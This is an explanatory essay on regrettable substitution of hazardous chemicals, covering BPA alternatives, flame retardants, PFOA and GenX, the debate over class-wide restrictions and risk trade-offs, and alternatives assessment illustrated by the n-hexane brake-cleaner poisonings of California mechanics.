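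*What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites an American study that detected BPA in 96 per cent of urine samples and its substitutes BPS and BPF in 89 and 67 per cent. Food Packaging Forum describes a Belgian study in which levels of five BPA alternatives were higher in 2018 than in 2015, while BPA levels had not changed significantly. In that group, at least, the substitutes seem to have added to people's exposure without yet replacing BPA.

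### Brominated flame retardants and organophosphates

Manufacturers add flame retardants to foam, textiles and electronics to slow the spread of fire. In the 1970s they replaced one brominated family, PBBs, with another, PBDEs, whose molecules differ mainly by an extra oxygen atom between their two rings. PBDEs build up in living things, and researchers linked them to effects on the nervous system and behaviour. The European Commission and California acted against them in 2004, and American producers agreed to withdraw two of the three commercial mixtures that year and the third from 2009.

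Some companies chose another close relative, decabromodiphenyl ethane. But much of the market went to organophosphate esters, which are based on phosphorus and are not closely related to PBDEs. By 2015 Europe was using about 90,000 tonnes of phosphorus flame retardants a year, twice as much as brominated ones, according to *Organophosphorus Flame Retardants*, a 2020 review. *Distribution and Risk Assessment of Organophosphate Esters in Agricultural Soils and Plants* reports that world consumption of organophosphate esters, including their use as plastic softeners, had reached 1.05 million tonnes by 2018.

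Manufacturers mix most of the old and new chemicals into foam or plastic without bonding them to it, so the chemicals gradually escape into dust and air. A sofa containing a replacement can therefore expose its owner in much the same way as one containing the banned chemical.

The evidence of exposure to organophosphates is strong, but the evidence of harm is less conclusive. By 2020 the European Chemicals Agency was considering restrictions on three chlorinated organophosphates because they were widespread in the environment and might damage health. Sweetman, writing that year, said only that the switch had "raised questions about regrettable substitution". Organophosphates also differ so much from one another that no single result can show whether the group is better or worse than PBDEs. *A Review of a Class of Emerging Contaminants* explains that small, volatile ones evaporate and settle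 on dust, heavier ones bind to soil, and chlorinated ones dissolve more readily in water, where they threaten aquatic animals.

In California, a fire-safety rule kept up the demand for such chemicals. In the 1970s the state introduced a flammability standard for furniture, which manufacturers met with flame retardants. California later banned the PBDE mixture used in foam but kept the standard, so manufacturers switched to other flame retardants. According to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*, an account of the state's programme for measuring chemicals in people, a revision of the standard that took effect in January 2014 removed the need for flame retardants in upholstered furniture.

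### PFOA and GenX

Manufacturers used PFOA to make non-stick coatings such as Teflon. PFOA has a chain of eight carbon atoms and stays in human blood for years. In the 2000s and 2010s, producers replaced it with shorter molecules, including GenX (also called HFPO-DA). GenX has six carbon atoms and an oxygen atom within the chain, but it has the same strong carbon–fluorine bonds.

The evidence that GenX persists and moves easily through water is strong. How toxic it is, compared with PFOA, is harder to say. Sweetman reports studies suggesting that the intrinsic toxicity of the fluorinated alternatives may be as high as that of the chemicals they replaced, while the evidence that they build up in the body is less clear. Both findings matter, because the amount in someone's blood depends on how quickly the body gets rid of a chemical as well as on how much goes in. With a steady daily intake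 *D*, a half-life in the body of *t* days and a volume *V* through which the chemical spreads, the concentration eventually settles at about

*C* = (*D* × *t*) ÷ (0.69 × *V*).

If two chemicals are equally toxic at the same blood concentration, but one leaves the body ten times faster, people can swallow ten times as much of it before reaching a harmful level. GenX could therefore be as toxic as PFOA inside the body and still do less harm at the same concentration in drinking water. This advantage may not last if GenX keeps accumulating in rivers and groundwater.

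EPA's 2024 drinking-water rule allows 4 parts per trillion of PFOA and 10 of GenX. The law requires EPA to set each limit as close to its health goal as is feasible, and the goal for PFOA is zero, so the limits do not show that PFOA is only two and a half times as dangerous as GenX. The scientific case against GenX rests mainly on animal experiments, and its manufacturer, Chemours, has challenged that case in court.

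### The argument for restricting whole families

Campaigners and a growing number of regulators want rules that cover a whole chemical family. Their argument has three premises:

1. Chemicals with similar structures tend to share hazards.
2. Testing them one at a time takes too long to protect people.
3. While data are missing, restricting a safe relative by mistake does less harm than allowing a dangerous one.

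If all three hold, a government should restrict the family and exempt a member only when someone shows that it is safe.

Bisphenols are fairly good evidence that chemicals with similar structures share hazards, because BPS and BPF act on the same hormone receptors as BPA, though their strength varies. The evidence from PFAS is clearer for persistence than for toxicity. Organophosphates provide little evidence, because they replaced brominated chemicals from a different family.

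The second premise is the strongest. Sweetman cites an estimate of more than 350,000 industrial chemicals on world markets, and the PFAS family alone has at least 10,000 members. If the EU evaluated a hundred PFAS a year, it would need a century to finish. The formal process for the whole family took almost five and a half years, according to *Universal PFAS Restriction*, by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific. That includes preparation time and is counted from July 2021, when national authorities registered their plan to propose a restriction. This is slow for one decision, but much faster than evaluating thousands of chemicals one at a time.

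The third premise is a judgement about the costs of two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an untested relative is hazardous, *L* the loss if companies sell it and it proves hazardous, and *G* the benefit that people lose if the government restricts it and it was safe after all. Restriction has the lower expected cost when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

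If a hazardous stain-resistant carpet finish would do nine times as much harm as people would lose by giving up a safe one, restricting the finish makes sense once the chance that it is hazardous exceeds 10 per cent. For a component of a heart implant, the benefit of a safe version might be three times the possible harm, so the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. Persistence increases the possible harm because a government that discovers its mistake cannot take the chemical back out of the groundwater.

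The final clause, "unless someone shows that it is safe", also needs a standard of proof. A class rule covering branched alkylbenzene sulfonates, detergent ingredients that broke down poorly, might have caught the linear form that successfully replaced them in 1964. Its makers could easily have won an exemption, because testing whether bacteria digest a molecule is quick. Showing that a bisphenol has no effect on hormones at any stage of life is much harder, so requiring that proof could amount to a permanent ban.

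### Objections to class rules

Chemists and companies often object that chemicals in the same family can differ greatly. Fluorene-9-bisphenol, another substitute for BPA, blocks oestrogen instead of imitating it. In *Fluorene-9-bisphenol is anti-oestrogenic and may cause adverse pregnancy outcomes in mice*, researchers found that it could leach from plastic bottles into drinking water and that doses of 2 milligrams per kilogram every three days harmed pregnancies in mice. Standard tests of BPA in rodents had found no reproductive harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 75 times the average daily dose in that study, though other researchers have reported effects of BPA at far lower doses. Differences within a family can make a substitute either worse or better than the chemical it replaces. The 2020 review of BPS acknowledges that each bisphenol acts differently in the body, but still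 recommends the same legal restrictions for BPS as for BPA.

Another objection is that a class rule removes useful chemicals along with the dangerous ones. PFAS are in raincoats and fast-food wrappers, which people could make without them, but also in medical devices, industrial seals and military equipment, where a failure could kill people. Exemptions can protect such uses. However, according to *„Amžinųjų chemikalų“ yra ir keptuvėse*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee says that exemptions would add emissions whose risk nobody controls, and considers a full ban the most effective way to reduce emissions.

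Chemical families are also hard to define. News reports put the number of PFAS covered by the European proposal at about 10,000, while CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives about 14,000. The proposal defines PFAS by structure, broadly as any molecule with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, so it covers refrigerants that turn into TFA as well as PFOA and GenX. California's monitoring programme defined its category by both structure and use, as brominated and chlorinated organic compounds used as flame retardants. This includes chlorinated organophosphates but not those without chlorine or bromine, so a manufacturer could still switch to them.

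A rule that restricts a whole class of chemicals can still push companies to another family that is just as poorly understood. Some of the PFAS replacements that the OECD examined came from different chemical families, and their hazard data were also incomplete. Class rules are best at preventing the most predictable mistake, which is choosing a near copy of the banned chemical. To prevent other mistakes, regulators also have to compare different ways of doing the job the chemical did.

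### The law in 2026

The EU's rules on bisphenols in food packaging go only part of the way towards restricting the whole class. Commission Regulation 2024/3190, adopted in December 2024, bans BPA from most materials that touch food, including can linings. Most products had until July 2026 to comply, and some have until January 2028. The regulation also covers other bisphenols, but only those the EU has officially classified as a serious hazard, for example as toxic to reproduction or disruptive to hormones. A bisphenol can therefore still fall outside this part of the ban because it has not been tested enough to classify.

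The proposed PFAS restriction is much closer to a rule that covers a whole class of chemicals. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban in 2023. The agency's risk assessment committee backed a restriction on the whole group in March 2026. On 19 November its socio-economic committee also supported a ban, but with exemptions for particular uses.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), a law firm's analysis, companies would normally have 18 months to stop using PFAS. The committee did not assess eight further sectors in detail, among them printing, sealing, machinery, explosives, technical textiles and some medical and military uses. It recommended temporarily exempting all eight until someone evaluates whether a ban would be proportionate. The proposal would therefore let these uses continue while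 data about them are missing, although it would no longer treat missing data about a chemical as a reason to allow it.

The committees also want companies with exemptions to limit their emissions, for example through site management plans and reporting. However, the socio-economic committee found too little information to weigh the costs and benefits of these measures, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026). The European Commission must now draft the restriction, and member states will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the EU plans the legislation for early 2027.

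The future of US limits on GenX is uncertain. Besides limiting GenX to 10 parts per trillion, the 2024 rule limits mixtures of GenX and three other PFAS through a "hazard index". A water company divides the concentration of each chemical by the level that EPA considers safe for health, and the sum of the results may not exceed 1. If the safe level is 10 parts per trillion for both GenX and another of these chemicals, water with 6 parts per trillion of each meets both individual limits but exceeds the hazard index limit, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The index is a compromise between single-substance rules and class restrictions. It accounts for the combined effect of related chemicals, but EPA still needs enough data to set a safe level for each one.

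EPA now wants to remove the GenX limit and the index. Its objection is procedural, according to *From CERCLA to Drinking Water* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Pillsbury. In 2023 EPA proposed regulating these chemicals at the same time as it proposed the limits, and it now agrees with its opponents that the law required it to take public comment separately on the decision to regulate. It still defends the limits on PFOA and PFOS, for which it followed the longer procedure. The appeals court in Washington refused in January 2026 to strike down the disputed limits immediately, and in May EPA formally proposed to rescind them.

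The court heard the full case on 18 September 2026, including Chemours' scientific challenge on GenX. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026) predicts that the limits on PFOA and PFOS will survive and that the others may not. Until the court or EPA removes them, all the limits remain in force, and water companies must finish their first round of testing by April 2027 and comply by April 2029. If the GenX limit is removed, federal law will restrict PFOA in tap water but not the chemical that replaced it, though nearly 30 states have their own PFAS standards.

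## Whether the danger of a bad substitute is a reason not to ban

In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule against asbestos, partly because the agency had not considered the toxicity of the likely substitutes. Rascoff and Revesz quote the judges' warning that EPA, "eager to douse the dangers of asbestos", might increase the risk of injury. Supporters of class rules instead see the danger of bad substitutes as a reason to restrict more chemicals.

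### The argument

Graham and Wiener, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, developed the reasoning behind such rulings. It has four steps:

1. Reducing one risk often increases another.
2. Regulators concentrate on the target risk and overlook the other one.
3. A rule that looks protective can therefore leave people worse off.
4. Since there are risks on every side, a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option, including doing nothing, and so gives no guidance.

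The first three steps are common to all of them. Sunstein argued for the fourth in a magazine article, Regulation's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

None of them concluded that governments should stop banning things. Graham and Wiener wanted Congress to tell agencies to "reduce overall risk". They also proposed a new agency that would work like a family doctor, looking at a problem as a whole and referring parts of it to specialists. As a last resort, courts would strike down a rule when there was strong reason to suspect that its side harms outweighed its benefits. Sunstein wanted the law to stop agencies, where feasible, from creating risks greater than the ones they were reducing. Under all these proposals, officials would compare risks before acting. In a lawsuit, though, the argument targets one rule, and if it succeeds, the original hazard usually stays in use.

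### How often reducing one risk raises another

There are plenty of examples of the first step. White asbestos inside a school wall poses little risk, but removing it stirs up fibres that endanger the workers. Sodium nitrite in cured meat may cause cancer, but it also prevents botulism. Stricter safety rules for nuclear power could raise its price and push electricity companies towards other dangerous fuels. These examples show that trade-offs happen, but the argument is that they happen often.

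Hansen and colleagues examined that claim using cases from the literature, including airbags, mercury in fish, DDT and malaria, antibiotics in animal feed, and licensing rules for elderly drivers. They judged that only a small number were genuine trade-offs. In many cases a safer alternative had been available when officials made the decision. In others the new risk never appeared, or officials had ignored it for no reason the researchers could identify. They concluded that worry about trade-offs is not a reasonable argument against precaution in future.

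This finding is narrower than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as a genuine trade-off. If officials could have chosen a safer alternative, the case doesn't count as one, even though the harm still happened. MTBE was not a true trade-off, since refiners had other ways to prevent knock, yet it still polluted wells. Another case involves California car repair shops that used the solvent n-hexane, where researchers linked mechanics' occupational disease to environmental policy. Water-based brake washers were an alternative. The study is good evidence that many of the new harms were avoidable, but not that they were rare.

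The researchers also had a prior position on the subject. Krayer von Krauss had co-written the critical chapter on MTBE, and Tickner had edited books on putting the precautionary principle into practice. Graham and Wiener, whose 1995 book supplied several of the cases, published a comment in the same issue.

Some predicted harms have turned out to be small or doubtful. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged a stricter limit on ground-level ozone, arguing that this ozone screens out ultraviolet light and that reducing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal appeals court told EPA to consider the point, and in 2001 the agency concluded that the effect was negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air. EPA based this conclusion on calculation rather than observation. Two economists, one of whom had written studies the challengers relied on, complained that the agency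 had not updated its risk assessment.

A more famous example is the 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru. Graham and Wiener cite a *Nature* report that traced the epidemic to a miscalculation of risk, and they use it to warn against cutting chlorine in drinking water out of concern that it may cause cancer. Tickner and a colleague published a rebuttal in 2005, cited by Hansen and colleagues, that called the epidemic "not a case of precaution gone awry".

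### Whether regulators look only at the target risk

Rascoff and Revesz accept much of the second step. They agree that agencies suffer from "tunnel vision", but think it makes them overlook good side effects as well as bad ones. EPA's approval of MTBE without considering groundwater also supports the second step.

But EPA looked much more widely when it tightened the limit on lead. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) sets out the agency's analysis of a cut from 1.10 to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. Besides children's health, the analysis covered benzene and other aromatics, smog, carbon monoxide, crops, engine wear and fuel economy. The agency also took seriously a possible harm from the cut itself. Lead protects the valve seats of some older engines, the surfaces the valves close against, and without it the seats can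 wear away.

That worry led EPA to put off a complete ban and ask the public for evidence on how much lead such engines needed. Farmers' machinery was a particular concern. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, cites three vehicle studies that suggested between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon, so the limit of 0.10 left some margin. This is a good model of how to handle a predicted side harm, because the agency estimated it, allowed for it and still removed most of the lead.

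Even so, none of the eight chapters in the 1985 analysis deals with groundwater, though the oil industry already knew how MTBE behaved there. Graham and Wiener's second step is too strong, because regulators sometimes study many side effects. It would be more accurate to say that regulators study the side effects their own specialists know about. The 1985 team knew about air, engines and children's health, and a more careful analysis by the same people could easily have missed the risk to wells again.

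Congress has written the critics' point into some laws. Since 1996, for example, EPA has had to analyse any increase in health risk that could result from complying with a new drinking-water standard.

### The side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz mainly object that ignoring helpful side effects always makes regulation look worse than it is. They argue that the bias arose because the method became popular during two periods of hostility to regulation, after the elections of 1980 and 1994.

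They offer many examples of helpful side effects. Artificial wetlands built to clean sewage also absorb floodwater and store carbon. More than 600 species of plants live in treatment wetlands in the United States, and a treatment wetland in Orlando, Florida, attracts 10,000 visitors a year. Cutting greenhouse gases also reduces ordinary air pollution. Doctors first prescribed aspirin for pain and fever and later found that it helps to prevent heart attacks. Manufacturers withdrew thalidomide in 1961 because it caused birth defects, but American regulators approved it in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy.

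Graham and Wiener had considered side benefits but expected them to be less common than side harms. In their view, organised groups press officials to remove a risk, and officials have little reason to care if the risk shifts to people who are not represented. They saw no comparable pressure to produce side benefits. An official who noticed one, they thought, would either ask the beneficiaries for political support or narrow the rule so that they got nothing for free.

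Rascoff and Revesz reply that this argument applies only to risks that move from one group of people to another, which are two of the four kinds of trade-off in Graham and Wiener's grid. A group lobbying for a rule also has good reason to advertise the rule's side benefits, because they bring in allies. Trimming side benefits from a rule is also difficult and often impossible. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide also reduces greenhouse gases, and an official could hardly keep one effect without the other.

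The reply is persuasive, but neither side measured how often side benefits occur. Both argue from the incentives of lobbyists and officials. Rascoff and Revesz do give one reason why side harms might seem more common than they are. American drug companies must report serious harms in clinical trials within seven days, but nobody requires them to look for unexpected benefits with the same urgency. Revesz had also represented environmental groups in the Supreme Court case over the ozone limit, though on different issues, so he was not a neutral party.

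### Adding it up for lead in petrol

Let *T* be the harm that ends when a hazard is removed, *E* the side benefits and *N* the new harm that the substitute causes. The net gain to health and the environment is

*T* + *E* − *N*.

A ban leaves people worse off than inaction only if *N* is greater than *T* + *E*. When nobody knows whether the substitute is harmful, *N* should be multiplied by *q*, the chance that it is. The ban is then still worthwhile on average as long as

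*q* < (*T* + *E*) ÷ *N*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would remove 100 units of harm and bring 10 units of side benefit, and that a bad substitute would cause 150 units of harm. The ban makes sense unless the chance of a bad substitute is above 110 ÷ 150, or about 73 per cent. A ban can therefore be worth the risk even when a bad substitute is quite likely. The money cost of the change, *C*, must also be subtracted from the benefits.

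For lead, the 1985 analysis covered these items:

| Part of the sum | What EPA counted |
|---|---|
| Harm removed (*T*) | Children's illness and learning difficulties |
| Side benefits (*E*) | Cleaner exhaust, less wear on exhaust systems and spark plugs, fewer oil changes, better fuel economy |
| New harm (*N*) | Possible wear of valve seats in some engines |
| Money cost (*C*) | Extra refining |

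A 1983 survey found that people were putting leaded petrol into about 15.5 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded, which damaged their catalytic converters. Once hardly any lead was on sale, drivers could do less damage this way, so the exhaust was cleaner.

Published totals show benefits exceeding costs, but by different amounts. Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, a summary by campaigners who collect industry's exaggerated warnings about regulation, puts the excess at 700 million dollars. EPA's review of 15 of its own economic analyses puts the increase in net benefits from eliminating lead at 6.7 billion dollars. Much of the difference probably comes from evidence that lead raises adults' blood pressure. The 1985 team calculated the value of avoiding this effect but did not rely on it because the studies were so new.

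These totals leave out MTBE's damage to groundwater. One rough check is to add that damage at a deliberately high price. The Resources article *Measuring the Benefits of Reduced Exposure to Lead* reports an estimate that the fall in lead exposure between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s raised the lifetime productivity of each year's newborn Americans by $110–320 billion. Newer evidence on how ability affects earnings lowers the range to $70–150 billion. The estimate covers lead from all sources, including paint, so only part of the gain comes from reducing lead in petrol.

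Take the lowest figure, 70 billion dollars, and ignore every side benefit. For the new harm, take the highest estimate of MTBE's costs in California, about 2.7 billion dollars a year. For the money cost, take 0.5 billion dollars a year, since Schwartz (1994) reports that EPA expected removing the lead to cost more than 500 million. If *s* is petrol's share of the gain from lower lead exposure, removing lead was worthwhile when

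*s* × 70 > 2.7 + 0.5,

which means when *s* is more than about 4.6 per cent. Doubling the refining cost raises this to only 5.3 per cent. Petrol's real share must have been far larger, because the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent in the four years when refiners halved their use of lead.

The MTBE figure covers only California, which has about an eighth of the American population, so a proportional national bill would be about 22 billion dollars. But nearly all of that comes from the oxygen requirement rather than from replacing lead. In 1984, when refiners were adding MTBE mainly to prevent knock, they used only about a thirteenth as much as American companies produced in 1995. If the damage is proportional to the quantity, the part due to replacing lead comes to about 1.7 billion dollars, less than the figure used above. The dollars are from different years, and proportional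 damage is a crude assumption, but the margin is wide enough to allow for large errors.

Some economists also count the deaths that an expensive rule might cause by leaving people less money for food, housing or medical care. Ralph Keeney estimated that every 7.25 million dollars of regulatory cost, or 14.7 million in 1999 dollars, leads to one death. At that rate a rule costing 500 million a year would cause between 34 and 69 deaths a year, depending on which year's dollars are used. Keeney did not explain how the spending would cause deaths. Graham and Wiener leave such deaths out because any government spending would have the same effect, while Sunstein includes them. At the 6 million dollars per life that EPA used in 1999, even 69 deaths come to about 0.4 billion, which would barely change the result for lead.

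The danger of MTBE was a reason to choose a different replacement for lead, or to stop petrol leaking from tanks, not a reason to keep lead. A critic who wants to keep a hazard in use has to show that every available replacement would do more harm. The asbestos ruling was weak on this point because the judges treated the toxicity of the likely substitutes as a fault in the rule. Substitutes can cause cancer and still cause much less of it than asbestos, as the mineral fibres that replaced it did.

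### Whether precaution gives no guidance

Sunstein's fourth step depends on which precautionary principle he means. He distinguishes weak versions, which he thinks no reasonable person could object to, from strong ones, which tell people to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm until clear evidence shows it is safe. The strong version fails as he says when it is applied to both sides of a decision, because a government unsure about MTBE could have neither allowed it nor kept lead in gasoline.

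Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that two plausible ways of turning the principle into a rule for choosing between actions are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off at all between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of disaster in exchange for, say, convenient travel would break such a rule. Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) questions that argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

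These results apply only when the principle is a rule for choosing an action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists several other kinds of principle. Some concern evidence, such as how much proof of harm is enough, and others concern procedure, such as who has to prove that a product is safe. A rule that companies must test a substitute before selling it does not forbid every option, so it cannot paralyse anyone in Sunstein's sense.

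Harremoës and colleagues don't endorse the strong version of the precautionary principle either, because theirs also weighs the drawbacks of acting. Sunstein's criticism therefore barely applies to their version, but it is a fair warning to campaigners who apply the principle to a product and never to its replacement.

### When the argument delays a ban

Makers of a banned product have an interest in making this argument. When EPA suspended the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the 1970s, Shell objected that the suspension would not prevent any harm because farmers would switch to heptachlor, which it said carried the same cancer risk. The court rejected this, and the judge wrote that no law required that "all evils must be attacked at the same time". Even if Shell was right about heptachlor, its conclusion could still be wrong, because regulators could go on to restrict heptachlor too. Refrigeration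 companies likewise claimed in the 1970s and 1980s that the alternatives to CFCs were unsafe.

The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which campaigned for the phase-out of leaded petrol, says that the makers tried to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985, mainly by attacking studies of lead's effects on health. Manufacturers can therefore delay a ban without appealing to the danger of bad substitutes, and they would still have an incentive to do so if that argument were removed.

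In 1992 the White House office that reviews regulations also used this argument. It suspended its review of a workplace rule covering more than 600 air pollutants, reasoning that the cost would reduce workers' incomes and so damage their health. After protests in the Senate, the office backed down within days of a hearing. Congress's auditors later found that it had used the argument to avoid a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits.

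In another case the fear of substitutes had some basis. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided not to ban methylene chloride because manufacturers might turn to something worse, and a court upheld the decision in 1989. A consumer group had argued that the Commission should regulate the substitutes instead of forgoing the ban. Less than ten years later, firms did turn to 1-bromopropane, which damaged workers' nerves. The consumer group's remedy would have protected workers from both solvents.

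Estimating all the costs and benefits can also speed up a ban. Schwartz compares EPA's removal of lead from petrol with the US housing department's failure to get leaded paint out of homes, a job that would have cost billions. He thinks EPA succeeded partly because its detailed estimate of the benefits overcame objections to the cost, so that people argued only about timing. But removing paint was much more expensive and intrusive than changing a fuel, so the estimate cannot have been the only difference.

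### How often substitutions fail

If a hazard proves not to exist, *T* is zero, and any harm from the substitute is a pure loss unless side benefits offset it. The argument against precaution would therefore be stronger if many bans were false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined this fear, which they describe as a common complaint by critics of the precautionary principle, in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*. As their title suggests, they sorted claims of false alarm that were themselves mistaken. The second Late Lessons report likewise found that false alarms were rare compared with ignored warnings. This evidence weakens only part of the argument against precaution, because a ban on a real hazard can still lead to a bad substitute.

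Nobody has a reliable figure for how often substitutions fail. Graham and Wiener chose their case studies because each contained a trade-off, and Late Lessons covers cases selected because governments had ignored a danger. Hansen and colleagues started from cases already described as trade-offs, so their "small number" is a share of those cases, not of all bans.

Collections like these can look much the same whether failure is common or rare. As an invented example, suppose that companies make 1,000 substitutions, and that researchers write about 60 per cent of the failures but only 1 per cent of the successes.

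| Substitutions that fail | Failures written up | Successes written up | Failures as a share of published cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 300 | 5 | 98% |

Failure is five times as common in the second row, but the published cases would look nearly the same in both. More case histories would not help distinguish the rows, because researchers would choose the cases in the same way.

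To estimate the real rate of regrettable substitution, someone would have to list every substance that governments restricted in a given period, find out what replaced each one and follow the replacements for decades. The closest existing count covers only ozone-depleting substances, a single group of chemicals restricted under an unusually well-run treaty. It measures how many of their former uses moved to related gases, not how many replacements caused harm.

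Published cases can also leave out failures, because untested substitutes don't get listed as harmful. Bisphenol S was in consumer products for years before researchers had studied it much. The true failure rate could therefore be lower than the famous cases suggest, because few people write about the successes, or higher than the known failures suggest, because some harms have not yet been found.

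## Assessing alternatives before requiring a change

An alternatives assessment compares the possible substitutes for a hazard in a structured way before anyone chooses one. Even without a general failure rate, we can check whether such an assessment would have prevented a particular bad substitution. Brake cleaners containing n-hexane, which Hansen and colleagues included among their risk trade-offs, are a good test because doctors had known for decades that n-hexane damages nerves.

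### Nerve damage among car mechanics

In December 1998 a doctor told the California Department of Health Services about a 24-year-old mechanic whose hands and feet had gone numb. The mechanic had used one to nine cans of spray brake cleaner a day for 22 months. At least half of the cleaner was hexane, a petroleum solvent that usually contains 20 to 80 per cent n-hexane. His case appears in the US CDC's *Coccidioidomycosis in Workers at an Archeologic Site* (2001), an issue of its weekly bulletin named after an unrelated outbreak.

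State investigators then looked for other cases. They examined six of the 15 mechanics at one dealership and found one with the same condition. They also wrote to 291 neurologists, and the 58 replies identified one more case. All three mechanics had to stop work. By November 2001 one had returned after two years of rehabilitation, and the other two were disabled and unemployed, according to CDC's *Synopsis for November 16, 2001* (2001).

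Three cases is a minimum, since four-fifths of the neurologists never answered and about 80,000 people repaired vehicles in California. But one case among six volunteers, at a dealership that investigators chose for convenience, is weak evidence of the true rate.

Japanese researchers identified n-hexane as a nerve poison in 1964, in factories that laminated plastic. Later cases came from printing plants, sandal workshops and furniture factories on three continents. When hexane brake cleaners reached Californian repair shops in 1990, the danger had been on record for 26 years, a case of what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance.

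### Which solvents hexane replaced

California's ban on chlorinated solvents came too late to explain the three mechanics' illness. The state adopted it in 2000, and it applied to products made after 30 June 2001, when all three were already ill. In *Worker Exposure to Volatile Organic Compounds in the Vehicle Repair Industry*, Wilson, Hammond and colleagues (2007) write that earlier air-quality rules had inadvertently created demand for hexane cleaners from 1990 and for blends of hexane and acetone from 1997.

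The state limited volatile organic compounds, the vapours that help form smog, in consumer products. This made exempt solvents attractive to manufacturers. Perchloroethylene, the main chlorinated solvent in brake cleaners, gained an exemption in November 1996. Acetone probably appealed for the same reason, since EPA had stopped counting it in 1995.

The Montreal Protocol may also have contributed by phasing out 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a chlorinated solvent that mechanics had used, because it destroys ozone. The solvent may have been dangerous to mechanics too. Gitelman and Dement (1996), in *Simulated 1,1,1 Trichloroethane Exposure During Brake Repair*, reconstructed the exposure of a mechanic who had needed a liver transplant, though one case cannot show that the solvent was to blame. Of the 28 products listed in a state warning about hexane, seven had "non-chlorinated" in their names and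 one was called "ODC-free", meaning free of ozone-depleting compounds. Such labels identified the hazard that had been removed, much as "BPA-free" does on a bottle.

Hexane took only part of California's brake-cleaner market, and chlorinated products still made up 44 per cent of sales in 1997. The state banned perchloroethylene, methylene chloride and trichloroethylene because it regarded them as potential causes of cancer and because they polluted soil and water.

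### An assessment, step by step

Several government agencies and research groups have published methods for comparing alternatives. The U.S. National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) combines ten of them into 13 steps. Users can choose the order of some steps, and the later assessments of cost, performance and full life cycle are optional.

Assessors start by defining the job the chemical does. Looking for other ways to do that job, instead of for a similar chemical, is called functional substitution. Brake cleaner's job could be described as dissolving grease, cleaning a part, or keeping brakes working, and each broader description allows more options. The description also has to match actual use. The mechanics whom Wilson and colleagues observed used brake cleaner for all kinds of cleaning, and the first patient had sprayed it on tools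 and small spills.

The assessors must also decide whether they are replacing a single chemical or its whole family. Decabromodiphenyl ether is a possible substitute for its close relative pentabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant, unless the assessors are replacing the whole family.

The list of options should include other chemicals, materials and designs, as well as doing without. A rag can clean up most spills, and water-based washing units can clean brakes. If nothing suitable exists, researchers take on the task of developing something. The National Research Council does not pursue redesign very far, because its task was to compare chemicals. This is a serious limitation, because many uses of CFCs ended without a replacement gas.

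Assessors screen an alternative for hazards by starting with the least expensive information, such as how readily the substance evaporates or dissolves. For MTBE, those properties alone would have indicated a risk of groundwater contamination. Assessors then look for evidence of harm to people and wildlife.

GreenScreen, a scoring method from the American non-profit Clean Production Action, is one way to organise the results. The assessor rates a chemical on 18 hazards, including cancer, nerve damage, persistence and flammability, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a benchmark from 1 (avoid) to 4 (prefer). A high rating for cancer alone puts a chemical in benchmark 1.

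Based on the evidence available in 1990, perchloroethylene would probably have scored 1 and n-hexane 2, which means "use but search for safer substitutes". The individual ratings would have shown hexane's danger to nerves, but a buyer who looked only at the benchmark could have seen the higher score as a reason to switch to hexane. A summary score is useful for ruling out the worst options, but it can hide the kind of harm that a switch introduces.

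**Comparing exposure.** Wilson and colleagues watched 36 mechanics in ten shops, none of which had equipment to draw solvent vapour away from the work. No one wore a respirator while spraying, and most wore latex gloves, which do not keep solvents out. The mix of vapours they breathed was similar to the mix in the can, so an assessor could have predicted it from the ingredients.

Checking the amount against the legal limit would have been less helpful. In measurements on nine mechanics, hexane averaged 36 milligrams per cubic metre over a task. Half of it was n-hexane, so the average was 18, a tenth of California's workplace limit of 180. The researchers also found that total solvent vapour, in milligrams per cubic metre, was roughly

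12 × (grams sprayed per minute) + 29.

Using nine 425-gram cans over an eight-hour day releases about 8 grams of cleaner a minute, which gives a concentration of 125 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The first patient's cleaner was at most 48 per cent n-hexane, so on his heaviest days he would have breathed air containing about 60 milligrams of n-hexane per cubic metre, a third of the limit.

He became ill anyway. The formula accounts for less than half of the variation between tasks, so his real exposure may have been much higher than a calculation for a typical shop would show. Or the limit may have been too weak for this product. It applies to n-hexane alone, but animal studies suggest that acetone and a related solvent, methyl ethyl ketone, strengthen n-hexane's effect on nerves, and his cleaner contained both.

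Assessors also consider harm across the whole life cycle, including manufacture and disposal. For example, chlorinated solvents from engine degreasers were reaching sewage works, and hexane adds to smog. Water-based cleaners leave dirty water that needs treatment.

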